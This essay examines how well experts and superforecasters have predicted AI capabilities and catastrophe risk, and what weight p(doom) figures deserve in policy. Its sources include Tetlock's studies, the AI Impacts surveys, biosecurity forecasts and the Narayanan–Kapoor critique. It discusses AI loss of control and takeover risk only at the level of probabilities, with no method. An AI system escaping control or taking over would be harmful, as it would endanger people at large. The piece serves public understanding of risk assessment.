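The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and that year's risk forecasts will reveal even less about which group is more accurate. Superforecasters gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance and specialists gave it 0.35%, so if no catastrophe occurs, the result will favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.003 to one. Questions about progress will be much more informative. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would favor the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

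This asymmetry follows from making low forecasts, and it isn't unfair to the skeptics. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance already expects it not to happen, so they deserve little credit when it doesn't. But skeptics who are right will need many such results to show it, while one surprise can badly damage their credibility.

In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute can also check whether the people who were most accurate by 2025 still are. If their advantage fades over five years, there will be little reason to expect it to last until 2100.

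## How well experts have predicted technology

Most questions in the 2022 tournament haven't resolved yet, so its forecasters don't have a long record on AI. Experts in other fields have longer records in their own subjects, including some forecasts made decades ago. In most studies of these forecasts, proficiency means knowledge of the subject, and the question is how far into the future that knowledge improves predictions.

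### Political experts

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert prediction and published it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the mid-1980s to 2003, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living answered about 28,000 questions. For a typical question, they gave separate probabilities that something, such as a government's debt, would stay about the same, go up or go down.

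On average, the experts scored slightly worse than someone who gave every answer a one-third chance, and much worse than formulas that extended recent trends. They did better than students who had read only a short briefing, but knowing more than an attentive newspaper reader added almost nothing to their accuracy. Specialists on a country predicted events there no better than experts in other subjects did.

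Forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than their knowledge. Tetlock called people who explain most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many small ideas and often change their minds "foxes". Foxes were better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, perhaps because they knew enough to defend almost any story. This finding could apply both to those who fear AI because of one central theory and to those who dismiss the danger because "new technologies always turn out fine".

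Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2023 paper on forecasts up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the chances that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders, even in the short run. Border forecasts also lost accuracy faster as the time horizon lengthened.

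So expertise can improve forecasts made decades ahead, but only in some subjects. This may be because a nuclear program takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, which specialists know to look for, while borders often move after a sudden collapse or war. AI resembles both cases, since anyone can follow the growth in computing power, but a loss of control might come with little warning.

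### Scoring old technology forecasts

Records of technology forecasts are harder to score. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them for Open Philanthropy in 2019, in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, and found most too vague to call right or wrong. The forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Their forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple method, so a high score could just mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser concluded that we know little about how well or badly people forecast ten or more years ahead.

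A 2013 study by Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues is among the more careful attempts to measure how accurate technology forecasts are. It looked at forecasts that gave a year for an event, and counted one as a success if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast period. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of the longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though they had wider windows. An event forecast for 20 years ahead had a 12-year window, compared with three years for one forecast for five years ahead.

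Fye's team also found that expert opinion better predicted which events would happen, while data-based methods better predicted when. Forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late.

Kott and Perconti themselves reached a more favorable conclusion. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an intelligence officer. One statement was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 ratings in total and at least four for each statement. A technology counted as existing if someone, anywhere in the world, had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally.

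The paper describes the overall accuracy as "quite high". Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than forecasts about physical effects such as weapons and armor. The paper also cites an older study by Richard Albright, which found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

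Several of Kott and Perconti's choices probably raised the score. They excluded statements too vague to assess, and required only that a technology exist, not that armies adopt it. They also published in 2018, so the raters had to judge a few technologies before the deadline. But they turned hedged statements such as "X is possible if research on Z goes well" into plain predictions of X, which worked against the forecasters. The biggest limitation is that they scored only the predictions that were made, so a book could score well for drones, guided shells and robot scouts and still miss the technology that changes war most.

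### Predictions of human-level AI

Some pioneers of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Müller and Bostrom describe this tendency when they write that forecasts cluster around "in 25 years or so", regardless of when they are made. The date keeps moving back, which is a sign that forecasters are choosing a comfortable distance instead of estimating when human-level AI will arrive.

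Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and other writers have often repeated the claim. AI Impacts later found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and the two agreed. Their review is good evidence that predicted dates cluster, but it provides no evidence about whether expertise helps.

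Polls are better evidence than collected quotations because they include people whose views aren't exciting enough to quote. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. About 18% chose 20 years or less, which was clearly too soon. Another 19% chose 50 years and 25% chose more than 50, and neither answer looks unreasonable now.

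The second poll was held at a 2006 conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". These researchers and students probably underestimated how fast AI would progress, unlike the early optimists, who are easier to remember.

Experts have also misjudged how progress would happen. In 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom asked experts which kinds of research would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, allowing several answers. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, although current AI comes mainly from combining the last three.

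### Forecasts of test scores since 2021

In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts with clear answers. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the best AI scores on four standard tests. These were the results after the first year:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
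| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes (classifying images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Forecasters were least accurate on the mathematics test. The best score was about 7% when the contest began, and they didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Their forecast for 2025 seemed aggressive to Steinhardt at the time. Both groups in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on the same test.

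The last row is more worrying than its small error suggests, because it is the only one of the four tests that measures reliability under attack. AI capabilities improved faster than forecasters expected, but robustness improved more slowly than they expected. One robustness test over one year doesn't establish a pattern.

Good forecasters seem to predict AI less well than other subjects. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites data on 1,373 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, whose combined forecasts give more weight to people with good records. These forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 points, about 70% as much, on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

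### The AI Impacts milestones

The AI Impacts survey allows a check over a longer period, because it has asked researchers since 2016 when AI will be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. In the first round, between 24 and 52 of the 352 respondents forecast each task, according to the supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

Alexander graded the tasks in early 2023. The table below compares his median dates from the 2016 round with what had happened by late 2026. It follows his grades and adds two tasks in mathematics and one in everyday translation, which language models could do by 2023.

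| Compared with the 2016 forecast | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Early | New views of a filmed scene; transcribing speech; simple Python programs; open-ended factual questions; questions with no settled answer; explaining game moves; the Putnam mathematics competition; publishable theorems | 8 |
| On time | Poker; high school history essays; everyday translation | 3 |
| Late | Grouping unfamiliar images; sorting long lists; simple factual questions; phone banking; StarCraft; Angry Birds; Atari games after 20 minutes of practice; folding laundry | 8 |

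Three of the eight late tasks were late by a year or less. The other 13 tasks are hard to grade, or their forecast dates have not passed. Nine of them were forecast for 2026, including writing songs good enough for the US Top 40 and assembling any Lego set with a robot.

The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate contest, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human got 90. The respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2066. AI now proves results well above that standard, but the survey's wording also requires it to come up with the theorems itself and to do all this routinely. A stricter grader would leave this task open, though AI would still beat the forecast if it completed the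 task within the next 40 years.

Other grades depend on interpretation too. Alexander counts 3D video and transcription as done when he scores the 2016 forecasts but not when he scores the 2022 ones. The survey's sorting task required a system to learn to sort lists without being given the form of the solution, and a chatbot that has read thousands of textbook programs doesn't quite do that.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) graded the same tasks separately. The researchers' forecasts implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible by February 2023, and Levermore judged that ten were, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19 (0.21 in the LessWrong version), which worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 when Levermore made all the waiting times 1.5 times longer or shorter.

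Levermore calls this fairly good, but it's less impressive beside a simple alternative. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done, and so gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored

(10/32) × 0.72² + (22/32) × 0.28² ≈ 0.22

The experts did only slightly better. They knew roughly how many tasks AI would achieve by 2023, but not much about which ones. Levermore's method may be a little unfair to them, because it rounds many of their probabilities down. Still, the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, so the experts knew something about the order in which AI would achieve the tasks.

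### Why the same survey did worse in 2022

The 2022 round asked a similar group about the same tasks, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander found that nine of the tasks happened earlier than the median forecast and none happened on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

Some of the forecasts were already wrong when respondents made them. An AI beat top poker professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Respondents may have thought this was a trick question, but that wouldn't explain their forecasts for five other tasks, which they expected to take between four and ten years. By Alexander's grading, ChatGPT accomplished all five about three months after the survey closed.

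Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. "About six years" is a polite way to say that a problem is hard but progress is likely, and it sounds equally reasonable in 2016 and 2022. If the task is done in 2022, the 2016 respondents look brilliant and the 2022 respondents look foolish, though neither group knew much. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates should have moved six years later if respondents always named the same number of years, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two.

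That explanation doesn't fit the mathematics forecasts, though. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast moved from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam math competition and from 2066 to 2037 for publishable theorems. Respondents had clearly noticed some progress and moved their forecasts in the right direction, but not far enough on theorems.

In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, the forecast dates for individual tasks changed surprisingly little. Grace and colleagues report that 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. In the same survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

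The 2023 round also added seven harder tasks. Respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Grace and colleagues. Three years later, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, although the survey's question was about solving such a problem without further human input. Respondents thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can already do both. Respondents expected AI to need 17 years to install the electrical wiring in a house, and nothing has yet contradicted that forecast.

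### Whether the errors run in one direction

Since 2021, AI's abilities have mostly improved faster than forecast. But some of the 2016 forecasts were too early and others too late, and Simon's generation was too early by decades. So the recent errors don't show that experts always underestimate AI, or that every predicted date should be moved closer.

The type of task explains part of the difference. On the AI Impacts list, the tasks that arrived early mostly involve language, code and mathematics, while those more than a year late include three video-game tasks and folding laundry. Levermore noticed this split in 2023. It resembles the findings of Albright and of Kott and Perconti that information technology did better than machines that have to act on the physical world. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were likewise too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

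Predictions of human-level AI also ask for much more than a test score does. A machine that can do every task has to master the hardest one. Suppose that such a machine needs ten separate abilities, and that each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2035. If they were independent, the chance of having all ten would be only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

One advance can produce several abilities, so they are not independent, but the calculation still shows that a forecaster can easily be too early about when machines will have all of them while being right, or even too late, about most of them. Simon saw machines do things that are difficult for people, such as proving theorems in logic, and assumed the rest would follow. Someone today could make the same mistake by assuming that machines that do well at mathematics will soon be able to do plumbing.

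Researchers' choice of tests also introduces some bias. They design tests to be difficult for current AI, so scores start low. A forecast of 13% on a new test can be too low by 80 points but too high by only 13. Companies then work hard to improve their scores on well-known tests. A surprisingly high score on one of these tests is therefore weaker evidence of general progress than it seems. However, it's hard to explain the case of the Riemann hypothesis this way.

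The experts' forecasting record gives good reason to expect AI sooner than they do for tasks done entirely on a computer with answers a computer can check, but not for robots or for AI's effects on the economy.

### Capability and danger

Even if experts underestimated what AI can do, concluding that they also underestimate the danger requires another step, which a study of biological risk illustrates.

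In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The participants also forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most thought it would take until after 2030, but experts and superforecasters were both wrong, as OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

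The institute had also asked experts how high the risk would be if AI passed this test. The median answer was 1.5%, five times the original estimate. Anyone who gave both answers should now believe the higher one, or explain what has changed. By their own standards, these experts underestimated the danger because they underestimated AI.

But the 1.5% is a forecast too, and it could be wrong in the other direction. Imagine an expert who thought AI had a 10% chance of passing the test in time, and that the risk would be 1.5% if it did and about 0.17% if it didn't:

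0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

Suppose the true risk with such an AI is 0.2%, because growing and spreading a virus takes skills that the test doesn't cover. Then the expert underestimated the AI's ability but overestimated the danger. If the true risk were 5%, the expert would have underestimated both. We can't tell from the test result whether the expert's estimate of the danger was too high or too low.

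Danger also depends on what people do about it. When the experts imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. For equally capable AI, that estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Nuclear weapons are a case in which the ability to do harm spread further than the harm. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more could build them. This suggests that treaties and deterrence can restrain governments, but it isn't clear that anything similar would restrain an AI system or a lone terrorist.

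AI researchers don't seem to equate capability with danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but according to Grace and colleagues their mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey included more conferences, though respondents from the old and new ones had similar opinions. Opinion was already divided in 1972, when no computer could hold a conversation. In Michie's poll that year, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it "substantial".

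Faster progress is still some reason to worry more, because it leaves less time to make AI safe, and performance on the only robustness test in Steinhardt's contest improved more slowly than forecasters expected. How much more a person should worry depends on how dangerous they already thought rapid progress would be, as in the LEAP panel's conditional forecasts.

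## How much weight the probabilities can bear

In September 2026, p(doom) became what Axios called a "gut-level question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people". Researchers had used these numbers for years to compare their worries. Politicians have to decide whether to act on the numbers, and several critics think they shouldn't.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The most detailed case against the figures is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough to justify a restriction such as making a company stop releasing its models openly. They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*,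 adding that they do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan even advises the LEAP panel.

Forecasters usually justify a probability by counting similar cases. An insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. To estimate the probability that AI causes extinction, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The calculations with Laplace's rule support their view, since the same history gave 0.1% or 8% depending on which technologies counted as similar.

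A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Researchers have no such theory for AI. Some estimate when machines will match people by assuming that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain, but that wouldn't show whether people could control those machines.

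The remaining possible reason to trust a probability is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of calling elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced that aliens will land within a year. They add that a forecaster can have a good record despite habitually exaggerating small risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from Brier scores which of the two is better.

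The trillion figure overstates the difficulty, because only one question in a hundred in their example is about an event rare enough for the 1% floor to matter. A test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. Someone who gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events expects about five to happen. If none did, the forecaster was almost certainly exaggerating, because the chance of that would be under 1% if the forecasts were right. Researchers could therefore identify people who exaggerate rare risks in general, but they still wouldn't know whether those people exaggerate the risk of an AI catastrophe.

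The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, may provide a closer test. In the project, which Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*, AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Researchers can score the forecasts of smaller disasters and hope to learn something about the larger ones. But nothing connects a costly software failure with extinction the way physics connects small asteroid impacts with large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that any trend would describe current AI, not the future systems people fear.

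Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, such as selection, but not reasons why they might underestimate it. They defend this by arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast about something unprecedented.

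Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is the normal one for laws that limit speech or trade. For medicines the rule is reversed, so a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. The lack of a reliable probability can't settle the matter, because it favors free development under the first rule and caution under the second.

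### Whether a number lends false authority

Shendruk is more concerned with how the public hears these figures. A 10% estimate from the head of alignment science at Anthropic sounds scientific, but its only support is the speaker's reputation. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating a probability implies expertise, although no field has a record of predicting extinctions caused by AI.

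Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from more urgent problems.

Readers don't always learn much from the numbers, either. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer experts to state their fears in words.

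But words can be even less clear than numbers, which at least let people see that they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and "negligible" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another.

Katja Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts are rough, but she argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that every policy relies on a guess about the future. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes the guess down. Grace would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

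Her more modest argument is that researchers' doubts refute any claim that experts agree AI is safe. This is little help against someone like Yann LeCun, who gives his own reasons for not worrying and could be right even if most of his colleagues disagree. But the argument doesn't depend on exact percentages, because it only requires many researchers to be seriously unsure.

In the 2022 tournament, participants did much better than members of the public on questions that have since resolved, so Shendruk goes too far in claiming that experts guess no better than anyone else. This result is a reason to prefer the participants' guesses to a random person's, but it doesn't show that they can judge the risk of extinction. Grace and one of her critics, Thomas Dietterich, both want researchers to study the individual risks in detail instead of relying on the survey's numbers.

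Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than one number, so that a single probability doesn't hide how little they know. Imagine a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence justifies 1/6 confidence in rolling one. Up to four sides could have stars, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

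An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance might know a lot about the danger, or might know almost nothing and have only a little evidence that points three to one against catastrophe. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn admits the answers would still be guesses, but policymakers would at least learn whether an expert's low figure came from good evidence of safety or from a lack of evidence of danger.

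### Whom an outsider should believe

In September 2026 the writer Richard Hanania asked what non-experts should do with these numbers. He thinks they can usually trust a consensus, but the experts don't have one here. In one chart from 2022, experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

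Trusting the people who build AI doesn't lead to a single answer. The three Turing laureates' estimates differ by a factor of at least twenty, and by more than a thousand if LeCun's figure is the often-quoted "less than 0.01%". Builders also know more about what a system can do than about how governments, armies and criminals will use it. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Who are the real AI experts?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that national security specialists are relevant experts too, and says he hasn't seen many of them resign to warn about AI. Their silence is weak evidence that the risk is low, since many may never have studied the question.

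Safety specialists have studied the risk of catastrophe, and deferring to them gives a probability of about 25%, the median among the summit leaders. But most of these specialists chose the job because they were worried. Deferring to them would be more justified if specialists who started out as skeptics gave the same figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that anyone who insists on using the tournament's numbers should prefer those of the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. The two cite research showing that domain experts forecast worse than trained forecasters. But they wrote this before the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's first 38 questions and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate, with the experts ahead on AI. The superforecasters' record is still a reason to take them seriously, but it no longer justifies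 ignoring everyone else.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried reading the arguments instead of choosing whom to trust. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he describes them as layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to everyone first, such as that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The next layer contains the standard replies, the one after that contains the replies to those, and so on. Gowers had long relied on bottom-layer objections and found that specialists had answered them long ago.

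This helps an outsider recognize a bad argument on either side, but it probably isn't enough to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Gowers still felt far too uncertain to recommend a position, and the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration understood the other side's arguments well but didn't accept them.

### Three ways to average three experts

An outsider who can't choose among the experts could average them, but the result depends on the kind of average. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is

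(0.1% + 5% + 50%) / 3 ≈ 18.4%

The median is the middle answer, 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, multiply the three odds together, take the cube root and convert the result back to a probability:

odds = (0.001/0.999 × 0.05/0.95 × 0.5/0.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0375

probability = 0.0375 / 1.0375 ≈ 3.6%

The same three people therefore support a figure of 18%, 5% or 4%. The methods also react differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

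| Method | Original estimates | Lowest falls to 0.0001% | Highest rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.4% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 0.4% | 7.2% |

The mean is the right choice if one expert has the correct probability and you don't know which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on these grounds. But nearly 17 of the 18.4 points come from the most worried expert, so the result depends on giving that person a one-in-three chance of being right. If you lower that chance to one in ten and split the rest evenly between the other two, the mean falls to 7.3%. A commenter gave a more extreme example, in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying.

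The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to extreme estimates, whether high or low. That makes sense if people give extreme figures only when they have strong evidence. But an expert who says 0.0001% may know something important or may just be overconfident, and the method gives the estimate the same weight either way. It can also produce inconsistent probabilities. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen and three experts disagree about which, the three pooled probabilities may add up to less than 100%.

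If you use the median, you only have to assume that the middle of the group is sensible. But you ignore how far the other experts are from the middle, even if one of them has found a real danger that the rest missed. Another commenter noted that the median and the geometric method consistently beat the mean on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. Those questions don't show which method works best for a risk that experts place anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two.

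None of the three methods is right when experts have independent evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, and two experts each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Each has tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Someone with both pieces of evidence should triple the odds twice, to 1:1, and give 50%, which is higher than either expert's estimate. AI experts are unlikely to be in this situation, because most of them have read the same arguments.

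The choice can matter even for one person's estimate. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argued that means are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Bates thought it more likely than not that we live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That can be true and still give too much comfort. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world is one with a 1% risk and a 10% chance that it is one with a 50% risk. The typical world is fairly safe, but the overall probability of catastrophe is

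0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

The 5.9% is the relevant figure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the dangerous world accounts for most of the expected deaths.

### Forecasts that already assume a response

A low forecast can be correct and still be a poor reason not to act. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If people are sure to deflect it, the probability of extinction is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission for that reason.

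Some forecasts of AI risk probably work the same way. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that governments will regulate advanced AI, and thinks the risk is 1% with regulation and 20% without it. The overall forecast is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

If a minister hears "2.9%" and drops the regulation as unnecessary, the risk rises to 20% by the forecaster's own estimate. One of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will ban or curb the technology, and there is some evidence for this. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had more confidence in society's response than the worried participants did, and LEAP's superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. The published medians don't show how much these expectations lower the estimates.

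High figures can depend on the assumption that AI development will go largely unchecked. Evan Hubinger's 10% was for a future without proper safeguards, and the audience at Harvard had to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Comparing such figures with a forecast that assumes regulation makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

To decide on an AI policy, a government needs forecasts for two options it could choose, such as the risk with a licensing law and the risk without one. The experts on biological risk made a comparison like this when they estimated how far safeguards would reduce the danger of an epidemic. The reader with the asteroid example concluded that probabilities are useless for AI policy because AI has no clear baseline. Researchers can estimate how the climate would change if nobody cut emissions, but AI companies try to make their products controllable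 for ordinary commercial reasons, so it is unclear what AI development would look like without any safety work. That is a good objection to a single overall p(doom), but a government can compare two policies without that baseline.

### Whether 2% and 17% call for different policies

Another of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk enormously. This is right for cheap policies but not for expensive ones. The expected number of lives a policy saves is

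risk × share of the risk removed × 8.2 billion people

Gowers uses the same arithmetic to point out that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected lives. Now compare testing rules that would remove a tenth of the risk with a ten-year pause that would remove half of it. The shares are invented, but they show where the estimate matters:

| Risk of extinction | Saved by testing rules | Saved by a ten-year pause |
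|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3 million | 16 million |
| 2% | 16 million | 82 million |
| 17% | 139 million | 697 million |

The testing rules look worthwhile in every row unless they are very expensive, so someone who trusts the superforecasters should support them too. The pause has a larger downside because it would also delay AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 200 million deaths that AI could have prevented. In that case, the pause would do more harm than good if the probability of catastrophe is 2%, but much more good than harm if it is 17%.

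The calculation may understate the case for the pause. The same reader noted that AI able to cure all diseases would also be much more likely to be able to kill everyone. If so, the benefits should be weighed against the risk if AI becomes that capable, which is higher than the overall risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust using probabilities of catastrophe to justify policy. When billions of lives are at stake, even a made-up 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures, and if future generations count too, almost any probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Englander agrees but adds that the policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

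Testing rules might meet both conditions, but no decision about a pause can, because the value of a pause depends on how large the risk is. With the numbers above, the pause breaks even at a risk of about 4.9%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never states a probability. The median AI researcher has put the risk at 5% or 10%.
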